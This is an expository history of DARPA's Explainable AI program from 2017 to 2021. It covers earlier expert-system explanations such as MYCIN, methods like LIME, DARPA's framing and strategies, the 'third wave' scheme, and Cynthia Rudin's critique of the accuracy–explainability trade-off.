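# DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program, 2017 to 2021

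## Explaining AI systems before 2015

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US Department of Defense, ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program from 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build machine-learning systems that explain their outputs to users, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The program matters mainly because it pushed researchers to test explanations on people, at a time when the most accurate AI systems were often the hardest to explain.

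The problem is much older than the program, and an earlier generation of AI had a partial answer to it.

### Rules and traces

In the 1970s, researchers who wanted a computer to do an expert's job often interviewed the expert and wrote down the answers as if-then rules. One of the best known of these "expert systems" is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN asked the physician questions, and the physician could respond to any of them by typing WHY instead of an answer.

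*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (first published in 1977), reproduces a session in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, followed by the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, since the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection was not acquired in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY shows that the category matters because Rule 3 uses it to identify the organism. The command HOW shows how MYCIN established a condition. For the condition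 about oxygen, it displays Rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The physician had supplied the stain result, so HOW displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN reasoned backward from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions concerned identity. Any condition in those rules that it could not yet confirm became a new goal, which it pursued through other rules or by asking the physician. It stored these goals in a tree and recorded which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed. It could then answer a WHY question simply by moving up the tree, and a HOW question by moving down it. The program also translated rules into English mechanically, since they used only 60 basic functions and each function had a sentence template to fill in.

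William Clancey found that MYCIN's rules were limited as explanations when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule leaves this out because MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it, so a student who asked for the reason would only be shown the rule. Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first.

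Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared a program that cannot justify its actions to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. He studied an earlier program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask their questions aloud. A trace (a record of the steps the program took) could answer their questions about how it calculated things, but not about why its actions made sense. Sometimes they also did not understand what the program was asking them. When a user typed "why?" at the question about serum calcium, the program gave the accurate but unhelpful reply that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step toward beginning therapy. The trace also included bookkeeping steps, such as moving a condition from one internal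 list to another, that were likely to confuse a physician.

To fix this, Swartout had a second program write the advisor. This program started from medical facts about what causes what and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that makes it more dangerous. It recorded how each step of the advisor followed from these facts and principles. The new answers used that record to give the physiological reasons for each step. For example, the advisor lowers the dose for low potassium or high calcium because either one, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a lethal rhythm. The drawback is that someone must first write down all the facts and principles.

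In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used the name "explainable AI" for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player commands about 120 infantry soldiers in a city. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the platoon, such as what its mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The software answered by filling in sentence templates from a log of the game. It could report that a platoon was securing the perimeter of a building before assaulting it, but not why the perimeter came first, because its task descriptions fixed the order without giving a reason.

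Van Lent and colleagues also removed the explanations for squads and smaller units, partly because these had exposed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. This was an odd reason to remove them, since exposing such behavior is one of the main uses of an explanation. The Army's 2003 evaluation of the game reported nothing specific about the explanation feature, so no one yet knew whether the remaining explanations helped.

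### What learning changed

All of these systems contained knowledge that a person had written down, whereas a machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples. A classifier, for instance, is a model that assigns each input (a photograph, an email, a patient's record) to one of several classes, usually with a probability. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs mostly match the correct labels on the examples.

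A deep network has many layers of simple units, connected by numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. A network that recognizes objects in photographs may have millions of weights.

An engineer can log every step of a neural network's calculation, just as MYCIN logged its rules, but the complete log would be almost useless as an explanation. Swartout had already noticed that explanations drawn from a program's code make sense only if its variables stand for things the user knows. MYCIN's variables did, because people had chosen them, such as the stain, the shape and the site of the culture. A unit deep inside a network has no such name, and it may respond to a mixture of patterns that no word describes. An expert could also give the medical reason for MYCIN's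 tetracycline rule, even though the program didn't contain it. No expert can give a similar reason for a weight, which has its value because that value reduced the error in training.

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treated the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Older systems reasoned in symbols that people could more or less read, but they cost too much to build and failed in complex real-world settings. Learned models worked better but were more opaque. Gunning and Aha conceded in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the older systems' reasoning traces had fallen short of what users needed, so returning to those systems was unattractive even for the sake of explanation.

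Classifiers are easier to explain than systems that use reinforcement learning or answer questions about images. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by acting and receiving rewards, without labeled examples of the right action. It learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A single move may make sense only in view of a reward many steps later, so an explanation based only on the agent's input at that moment can miss the reason for the move. In visual question answering, the system receives an image and a question about it, such as what the man on the left is holding, and must answer in words. An explanation has to cover how the system handles both the question and the image.

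There are broadly two ways to explain a learned model's outputs. One is to train an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose structure a person can follow directly, so that the model serves as its own explanation. The other is to train whatever model performs best and then produce a post-hoc explanation for it. For images, this is often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. Post-hoc methods do not change the model's accuracy, but the explanation is separate from the model and can misrepresent it. A saliency map also does not show which features of the marked region mattered.

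### The tools of 2015 and 2016

Researchers had working examples of both approaches when DARPA was planning the program, and its three modeling strategies grew out of them.

For deep networks there was the deconvolutional visualization of Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014). It applies to convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, in which each layer scans the one below for small patterns. Zeiler and Fergus took the response of one unit, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels. The result is an image of the pattern that had excited the unit. This gives a researcher a good idea of what the layers have learned to detect, but it does not tell an end user, someone who knows the task but not machine learning, why the network called this particular photograph a truck. (Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues had just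 begun to train networks that write such reasons out in sentences.)

Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2015) developed Bayesian rule lists, an interpretable type of model, and used them to predict strokes. Each model is a sequence of conditions. If a patient has a certain diagnosis and is over a certain age, the model gives one level of risk; otherwise it checks the next condition, and so on to a default. The list resembles a fragment of MYCIN, except that an algorithm picks the conditions from data and favors short lists. A physician can check a prediction by reading down to the first condition that fits the patient. The approach suits tables of meaningful facts about patients but not images, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel is meaningless to people.

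The method that became best known explains a model without looking inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to summarize as a whole and still behave simply in the neighborhood of one input. Suppose that a classifier has labeled an email as being about atheism. LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model, which just adds up a weight for each word present, to the classifier's outputs, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

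$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the classifier, *x* the original email, *z* an altered copy, *z′* the list of which words that copy still contains, and π the weight for closeness, which shrinks rapidly as *z* gets further from *x*. A cap on the number of words that *g* may use, say ten, keeps the result readable. The user sees those words, with the weight of each for or against the label. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and LIME grays them out instead of deleting them.

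The LIME paper's email example shows how a list of influential words can help people choose between classifiers. The first classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages from the newsgroups it was trained on, but LIME's explanation showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, Christianity and atheism. A second version, trained on cleaned-up data, scored 88.6% on the newsgroups and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning mostly picked the better one when they saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side.

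In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations of its predictions, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These changes were large, but the same students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group did so without seeing the explanations. The students were also not the end users DARPA had in mind.

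It is harder to judge how far LIME's explanations can be trusted. On models simple enough that the truly important features were known, LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Its inventors acknowledged that it can fail when the model is sharply nonlinear even close to the input, or when the pieces chosen to represent the input cannot express the model's reason. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of image patches will reveal this. The inventors thought LIME was fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that fitting its explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

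Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues (2015) took a user-centered approach they called explanatory debugging, in which the system shows a person how it arrived at a prediction and the person corrects the reasons as well as the answer. DARPA singled out the work because it covered every step from principles of explanation to a prototype interface to a test of how well the explanations worked. But nobody had yet done the same for a deep network. The model in this work was a naive Bayesian text classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and is about as easy to explain as a learned model can be.

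### How DARPA runs a program

DARPA pays outside organizations, mostly universities and companies, to do its research. A program manager, who joins the agency for a few years, conceives a program, chooses the teams and supervises them. Programs can outlast their managers. David Gunning created the XAI program and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

DARPA planned the XAI program in two fixed phases, with 18 months for teams to demonstrate their methods on problems they chose, then 30 months of comparative evaluations on common problems. It offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants. It required monthly progress reports and expected to visit every team at least once a year. The government would choose the evaluator, so that the teams would not be the only judges of their own explanations.

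## How DARPA framed the program, 2015 to 2016

David Gunning spent about a year surveying researchers and comparing research strategies before DARPA asked for proposals. He had already managed AI programs for the agency, including the one that produced the technology behind Apple's Siri. DARPA published its call on August 10, 2016, and Gunning presented it to prospective bidders the next day. They had until November 1 to submit full proposals for work that DARPA planned to start in May 2017.

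### The case for explanation

DARPA's argument, slightly reconstructed, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine-learning systems will increasingly perceive, decide and act on their own.
2. People who cannot see such a system's reasons will misuse it, by relying on it when it is wrong, or reject it when it is right.
3. The Department of Defense, which expects to depend on these systems, therefore needs them to explain their decisions.

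DARPA explicitly stated the first premise and the conclusion. It mostly implied the second premise, by claiming that systems unable to explain their decisions would be less effective and by emphasizing "appropriate" trust.

The first premise was a forecast, but DARPA had good grounds to expect systems that were autonomous and could learn, because it already had programs working on each capability. In April 2016 the agency's director told a Senate subcommittee about a 130-foot ship meant to track submarines and sail for months without a crew, and about programs that used machine learning to jam radar signals nobody had cataloged yet (Prabhakar, 2016, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*).

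The second premise had much less support. None of the works DARPA cited in the call is a study of how people come to rely too much or too little on automation. The closest are the LIME paper and Kulesza and Burnett's work on explanatory debugging, and in both cases the inventors of the method ran the experiments.

In a May 2016 talk, which Defense One covered in *Pentagon research chief* (2016), Prabhakar showed a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush that a machine had identified as a baseball bat. She used it to argue that image classifiers were statistically better than people but made mistakes no person would make. This is a good reason to expect users to misjudge such a system, since they cannot find its weak points by imagining what a person would find hard. But the picture is only one example, and it doesn't show that an explanation would have helped.

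The military was worried about trust in autonomous systems. *New project wants AI to explain itself* (Defense One, 2016) connected the program with the Third Offset Strategy, the department's plan to keep a technological lead over its rivals, partly by teaming people with machines. It also reported that the Air Force had recently hired a contractor to work on trust in autonomous systems. Neither fact shows what would solve the problem.

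Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if explanations help people judge when to rely on a system, and help more than the alternatives do. A physician can sensibly prescribe a drug based on trial results without knowing how it works. Similarly, an analyst could go by how often a system had been right about similar items. An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

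DARPA planned to test part of this assumption by comparing explainable systems with ordinary ones that had only a basic interface. When bidders asked whether they could study how trust arises between people and machines, DARPA answered in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that research on how explanations create trust was in scope, but research on the general problem was not.

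### The users and their questions

DARPA's stated goal was a set of techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" matters because a good explanation of a bad system should lower the user's trust in it.

DARPA gave two examples of such users, an intelligence analyst and a test operator. The analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches huge collections of data. Many of these are false alarms, and the algorithm may get worse as new data drifts from its training data. The analyst has to decide which items deserve more time and which to report as evidence. The test operator tries out a new autonomous vehicle and has to decide how to use it on future missions, including ones its designers never planned for.

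DARPA's slides for bidders listed six questions that these users need the system to answer. Two of them, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", are about a single output. The analyst would ask them about a video that the algorithm had flagged, and the operator about a drone that had turned back halfway. Three others, "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", are about the system as a whole. These matter especially to the operator, who has to predict what the drone will do on a mission that nobody has flown yet and gets only limited help from an explanation of one past turn.

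The remaining question, "How do I correct an error?", was the most ambitious. DARPA thought correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time and treated it as extra credit. The corresponding answer on the slides is only "I know why you erred", which is less than knowing how to fix the error.

The analyst needs an explanation while looking at the flagged item, but the operator can get one in a review after the mission. Gunning told AFCEA for its article *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that the operator would want a debriefing on why a returning vehicle had succeeded, failed or turned around. DARPA told bidders that it would not count processing time in the evaluation. Slow explanations are less of a problem for this operator than for an analyst with a long queue.

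### A model and an interface

DARPA asked each team to build an explainable model and an explanation interface together. An explainable model is a learned model from which someone can draw reasons for its outputs. The interface presents those reasons to the user and lets the user explore them.

Gunning illustrated this with a picture of a cat in his DARPA update of November 2017. An ordinary classifier would give the user only the label "cat" and a probability of 0.93. He wanted a system that would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of another distinguishing feature. For this to work, something in the model has to correspond to whiskers. If nothing does, the explanation will be made up, however good the interface is. But even a model with many recognizable features is of little use to an analyst if the interface displays five hundred of them at once.

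DARPA wanted every team to combine a machine-learning group with a group that studied human-computer interaction, and it told bidders that the two areas would carry equal weight. The interface could use text, pictures, examples or analogies. DARPA expected users to need several rounds of questions and answers, but it would accept a single explanation if a team could make one good enough. It wanted the system to convey its uncertainty. A team could keep an existing learning technique and concentrate on explaining it better, but the call put more emphasis on new techniques.

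### Three strategies

DARPA proposed three strategies for getting an explainable model.

Deep explanation modifies deep learning to make networks easier to explain. A network's designer chooses its training data, its layers and the measure of error that training reduces, and DARPA hoped that different choices would lead networks to learn features people could recognize. Researchers had already found units that respond to familiar things, and Gunning's examples were a dog's tail, a wall and a door. If enough units can be labeled this way, the system can report which of them were active when it reached a decision. A designer can also build a network from smaller networks with known jobs, so that the sequence of jobs serves as an explanation. Another option is to train a second network to describe in sentences why the first gave its answer, much as captioning networks describe photographs. This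 is risky because the second network may learn to write sentences that sound right to people but do not match what the first network did.

Gunning also mentioned methods that highlight the part of a picture a network relied on. His example appears to be the husky and wolf classifier from the LIME paper. He presented its reliance on snow as a discovery by scientists, although they had planted the flaw deliberately. The example therefore shows that an explanation can expose a flaw, but not how often such flaws occur in practice.

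The second strategy was to train interpretable models instead of deep networks. Rule lists are the simplest kind, but DARPA was also interested in richer ones. It cited Bayesian Program Learning, which represents a handwritten character as a short program that draws it stroke by stroke. It also suggested models of cause and effect, and grammars that divide an activity into parts, roughly as English grammar divides a sentence into phrases. DARPA accepted that these models might be less accurate than deep networks.

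Model induction builds a simpler approximation of a model by experimenting on it from outside, without changing it, as LIME does. Gunning gave the example of a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) that a team trains alongside a complex system to explain what the system is doing. He acknowledged that the simpler model may not be the exact algorithm in the black box. DARPA also suggested that a program might "rationalize" the system's reasoning by generating a plausible story about it. This would work for almost any model, but the story may be false. None of the measures on Gunning's slides for bidders directly tests whether an explanation gives the real reason, although a false explanation should make it harder for users to predict what the system will do.

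Suppose the analyst's system flags a video of two trucks during loading, an example from the same slides. A system built for deep explanation might report that its units for "truck", "person" and "box" were active. An interpretable model might contain a grammar that defines loading as a stationary vehicle, a person carrying something toward it, and an object that ends up inside. A model-induction method might blank out parts of the video and rerun the classifier to find which parts it needs to detect loading. The grammar gives the most complete explanation, but it must first be made to work on real video.

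Bidders could combine the strategies or propose something else. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, so it wanted a portfolio of methods that would give future developers a choice of trade-offs between accuracy and explainability.

### Two areas for testing

DARPA also based the teams' two areas of work on the analyst and the operator. In data analysis, a system would learn to classify events in a mixture of video, images, text and other data. In autonomy, a system would use reinforcement learning to find a policy for a simulated vehicle. DARPA chose these areas because they paired important kinds of machine learning with important military problems.

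In data analysis, DARPA preferred problems where the explanation was not obvious from the video alone. A system that only pointed out trucks in a video would not tell the analyst much. In autonomy, DARPA wanted explanations of mission-level decisions, such as why a drone abandoned a search, rather than of how the drone controlled its motors. It suggested simulators including ArduPilot, an autopilot program that can fly a simulated drone, and OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for reinforcement learning.

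DARPA relaxed many of these preferences in its answers to bidders. For the first phase, teams could choose problems unrelated to defense. Teams could use self-driving cars instead of drones, and data sets with no images or video. The program was unclassified, so nobody could use classified data, even in the second phase.

This openness had advantages, since DARPA expected the teams to do fundamental research they could publish freely and encouraged them to release their software as open source. But it also let a team meet DARPA's requirements without showing its system to an intelligence analyst. Even if an explanation helped volunteers answer questions about everyday photographs, someone would still have to find out whether it helped an analyst with a real collection of surveillance video.

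### Limits on users and money

In the question sheet, DARPA also narrowed the kind of user the teams had to consider. It planned to recruit people with average expertise in the task who were not machine learning experts. It would not compare levels of expertise or require teams to tailor explanations to what a particular user knew.

This simplified the experiments because the teams did not have to model each user's knowledge. But Clancey had found with MYCIN that medical students needed reasons that an experienced physician could be expected to know already. An explanation that works for a person of average expertise may be too brief for a novice and tedious for an expert, and DARPA would not have detected either problem under its plan.

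DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. The total would be $6.4 million to $24 million a year, or roughly $26 million to $96 million over four years. At those rates, the eleven teams it eventually chose would cost about $35 million to $88 million over the same period. These totals exclude the team assigned to the psychology of explanation and the government evaluator.

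These are planning figures, not a record of what DARPA spent. The call set no total and made the size of each award depend on the proposals and the available money. The program was small by DARPA's standards. Prabhakar put the president's fiscal year 2017 request for the whole agency at $2.973 billion, and even $24 million a year is less than 1% of that.

### The third wave

DARPA officials also came to describe the program as part of a "third wave" of AI. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which ran the program, came up with this division of AI into waves. He recalled in Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023) that he began using it in 2015, partly to put his office's research in context.

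Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited* defined three waves of AI. In the first, handcrafted knowledge, engineers write rules for a narrow subject. The resulting systems can reason about that subject but cannot learn, and they handle uncertainty badly. In the second, statistical learning, engineers train models on large amounts of data. These models classify and predict well but have little ability to reason or use context. In the third, contextual adaptation, systems would build explanatory models of how the world works, and learn and reason as they met new situations.

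Prabhakar illustrated the step from the first wave to the second with DARPA's race for driverless vehicles across the desert. No vehicle finished in 2004. The vehicles could follow the route, but they missed real obstacles or detected ones that weren't there. Five finished the next year, and she credited a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from the sensor data.

The third wave was still a forecast. Launchbury's example, reported in Futurism's *DARPA Is Funding Research Into AI That Can Explain What It's "Thinking"*, was a handwriting recognition system that might need only one or two examples of how to form each letter, instead of 100,000 labeled images. This is close to the idea behind Bayesian Program Learning, one of the methods DARPA had cited in its call.

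Prabhakar connected the third wave with explanation before the call came out. In her May 2016 talk, she said she hoped for a third wave in which machines could explain themselves, build causal models and apply what they had learned to new domains. Her undated slides list explainable AI as a third-wave technology and include a diagram of the program's concept. They also mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in March 2016, so they date from that month or later.

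Yet DARPA set out the program's goals and structure in the call without using the term. The program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did not use it in October 2016 either. Launchbury presented the scheme to a wider public in a video that 33rd Square posted in *DARPA's Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Gunning then placed the program in the third wave on a timeline of DARPA's work in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, which date from late November 2017 or later because they reproduce headlines up to that month. By mid-2018 DARPA had added a sentence to the web page that called the program one of a handful it expected to enable third-wave systems. The idea was in circulation while Gunning was planning the program and may have influenced him, but he did not use it to make his case to bidders.

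The third-wave label also fits the program only partly, because "explain" has two meanings. A third-wave system's explanatory model represents something in the world, such as how a disease spreads. An explanation in the XAI program is an account of a system's decision for the person who uses it. A system can have either one without the other. For example, LIME can explain a classifier that identifies wolves only by the snow around them. Deep explanation and model induction were mainly ways to explain second-wave systems, while the causal models and grammars among the interpretable models came closer to the third wave.

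In September 2018 DARPA's next director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next. *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described it as a five-year plan worth almost $2 billion that covered all of the agency's AI investments and focused mainly on the third wave. The next month DARPA's deputy director put the figure at more than $2 billion (Highnam 2018, *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The XAI program had already been running for over a year, and most of the AI Next money was for other things. Part of the campaign aimed to make second-wave systems more robust and put them to use. Highnam conceded in DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* that the second wave was not finished.

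The scheme is a crude history of AI. *Third Wave AI?* (Conscious Entities, 2018) objected that the first wave lumps together some very different approaches. MYCIN, for example, belongs to the first wave, which supposedly handled uncertainty badly, but it attached a degree of certainty to its conclusions. It could also answer WHY and HOW questions, although Highnam labeled the first wave "describe" and reserved "explain" for the third. He dated the second wave from the 1990s but acknowledged elsewhere that its theory went back to the 1970s.

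DARPA's accounts of the first wave's record also differed. In the call, it dismissed early AI systems as too expensive and too brittle for the real world. Highnam (2019) told the Senate that first-wave technologies had been quite successful and cited tax-preparation software, though he agreed that writing the rules by hand was costly. Both descriptions are defensible, since handwritten rules suit a tax code, which is already a set of written rules, better than they suit a battlefield.

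The scheme is difficult to test as a forecast because Highnam's slides describe the third wave only as "emerging". Some people at DARPA had also seen earlier predictions about AI fail. In *The Three Waves of AI*, Dick Urban, a special assistant to the director, described to Harper a pattern in which interest surges, the technology doesn't deliver, and people lose interest again.

ChatGPT and similar chatbots can hold a conversation and can often pick up a new task from a few examples, two abilities that DARPA had associated with the third wave. But they were built with the second wave's method, statistical training, on a much larger scale. Launchbury returned to his three waves in 2023 to make sense of these systems, so he evidently still found the scheme useful, although it had not prepared DARPA's audience for how far statistical learning would go.

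## The performance–explainability curve and its critics, 2016 to 2025

DARPA's assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain became best known through a chart that Gunning showed to bidders in August 2016. He and Turek both kept using versions of it. The chart also drew the sharpest criticism of any part of the program.

### What the chart shows

The chart in DARPA's slides for bidders plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Its fifteen labels name learning methods of the day, some broad families and others single techniques. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees are at the opposite end, with methods such as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) in between. The axes have no units, the positions are not based on a data set, and the word "notional" appears beside "explainability".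 By DARPA's update of November 2017, Gunning had renamed the vertical axis "learning performance", which also covers agents that learn from rewards.

Readers have interpreted the chart in at least three ways. Some read it as a ranking in which deep networks are usually the most accurate and the least explainable. Others see a necessary trade-off, in which making a model more explainable always makes it less accurate. A third interpretation is that the chart maps the methods available in 2016, with empty space where researchers might add better ones.

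DARPA clearly asserted the ranking, though it claimed only that the ranking "often" holds. It was less consistent about whether the tradeoff is necessary. In its call for proposals, DARPA wrote that "there is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, which makes the tradeoff sound unavoidable. But in the preceding sentence it set the goal of improving explainability while keeping performance high, which would make no sense if every gain in one required a loss in the other. Gunning and Aha later softened the wording to "there seems to be an inherent tension".

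DARPA used the chart mostly to show where it wanted research to go. Gunning's next slides for bidders added the program's three strategies to it, and the 2017 version is titled "Goal: Performance and Explainability" and has the labels "Today" and "Tomorrow". DARPA could believe that developers in 2016 had to choose between accuracy and explainability, and still expect research to reduce the tradeoff.

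### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thought that developers often had no such choice to make. She was not hostile to the program's aims. DARPA had cited her Bayesian rule lists as a model for bidders, and her article acknowledges DARPA among its funders. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reprinted the chart as a "fictional depiction" of the trade-off and called it an example of blind belief in a myth. (She credited it to the call for proposals, but none of the call's six numbered figures is this chart.)

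Rudin pointed out that the chart looks like the result of running many algorithms on the same data, although nobody had done this. She also found it unclear which algorithms a real version should compare. A decision-tree algorithm from 1984 would probably be less accurate than a deep network from 2018, but this would not show that interpretable models are less accurate as a class.

Rudin also objected to treating the data set as fixed. Analysts normally examine their results, fix problems in the data and retrain the model, which is easier if they understand the model. Her example was a project predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, records of a new manhole inspection program and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger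 improvements came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones with meaningful inputs. Interpretability seems to have increased accuracy in this project, but Rudin doesn't quantify the improvement or estimate what a team using black boxes would have achieved with the same effort.

Rudin was more concerned about post-hoc explanations of models that help decide who gets bail or medical treatment. She argued that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user who knows that it agrees with the model 90% of the time still can't tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%.

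Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a program that approximates the model could wrongly give the person's being black as the reason for predicting an arrest. In Rudin's image example, a photograph of a husky, the saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it could not explain why the network preferred either label.

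This is a strong argument against treating a post-hoc explanation as a full account of a model, but partial explanations can still be useful. LIME's list of influential words, though only an approximation, revealed that a classifier of emails about religion depended on message headers.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin argued that on structured data, simple models like short rule lists often predict about as well as deep networks and random forests. Structured data here means tables whose columns each have a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of prior offenses.

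Her explanation for this uses the idea of a Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Choose a family of models *F* and a small margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within that margin of the lowest error in the family:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

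Because data are finite, very different models can fit them almost equally well. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can follow.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 borrowers have missed a payment before, and 240 of them default on their new loan. Of the other 700, 70 default. The rule "predict default if the borrower has missed a payment" makes 60 mistakes in the first group and 70 in the second, so it is 87% accurate.

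Suppose a complex model also finds four pockets of 20 borrowers among the 700, each defined by some combination of age, address and job history. In each pocket, 11 borrowers default. By predicting default for everyone in a pocket, the model makes 9 mistakes instead of 11. It makes eight fewer mistakes in total and reaches 87.8% accuracy.

A developer could use any combination of the four pockets, which gives 16 models. All of them, including the single rule, are between 87.0% and 87.8% accurate, so they all belong to the Rashomon set if the margin is one percentage point. The most accurate model and the simplest one disagree about 80 borrowers, but the most accurate makes only eight fewer mistakes. That advantage may not hold for new borrowers, because 11 defaults out of 20 is weak evidence that most of the next 20 borrowers in that pocket will default.

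Rudin's algorithms look for simple models directly, by charging a model for its size. They minimize

$$\frac{\text{number of mistakes}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and λ is the error a developer would accept to make the model one rule shorter. With λ at 0.01, the single rule for the borrowers scores 0.130 + 0.01 = 0.140. A list with four more rules, one for each pocket, scores 0.122 + 0.05 = 0.172, so the algorithm keeps the single rule.

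The number of candidate lists grows very quickly with the number of possible conditions, which makes the best list much harder to find. Rudin and her collaborators proved theorems that let their program, CORELS, rule out most candidates without checking them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list's three rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

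Rudin reported that this list was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on more than 130 factors and used in American courts. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and it is a black box only because the company keeps it secret. Rudin also cited more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted repeat offenses no better than interpretable ones.

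A 2018 competition by the credit-scoring company FICO tested Rudin's view more directly. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. The organizers did not ask anyone to try an interpretable model, presumably because they believed in the trade-off. Rudin's team submitted one anyway, which added up separate contributions from different factors, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

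Under the Rashomon argument, simple, accurate models are likely but not guaranteed, and Rudin presented the argument as something she suspected. In the borrower example, the single rule remains competitive because the pockets are small and finding them would add little accuracy. If a pocket held 100 borrowers of whom 80 defaulted, missing it would lower accuracy by six percentage points. A second rule could capture the pocket, but only if someone could describe it in terms people understand.

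### The harder case of images

Photographs are difficult because the useful patterns in them are combinations of many pixels. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that the field has no clear definition of interpretability.

Rudin's answer was a deep network with an added layer of prototypes. In training, the network picks out typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a blue jay. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adding up the evidence for each species. The user can see the matching parts, which are what determined the classification. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, though harder to train.

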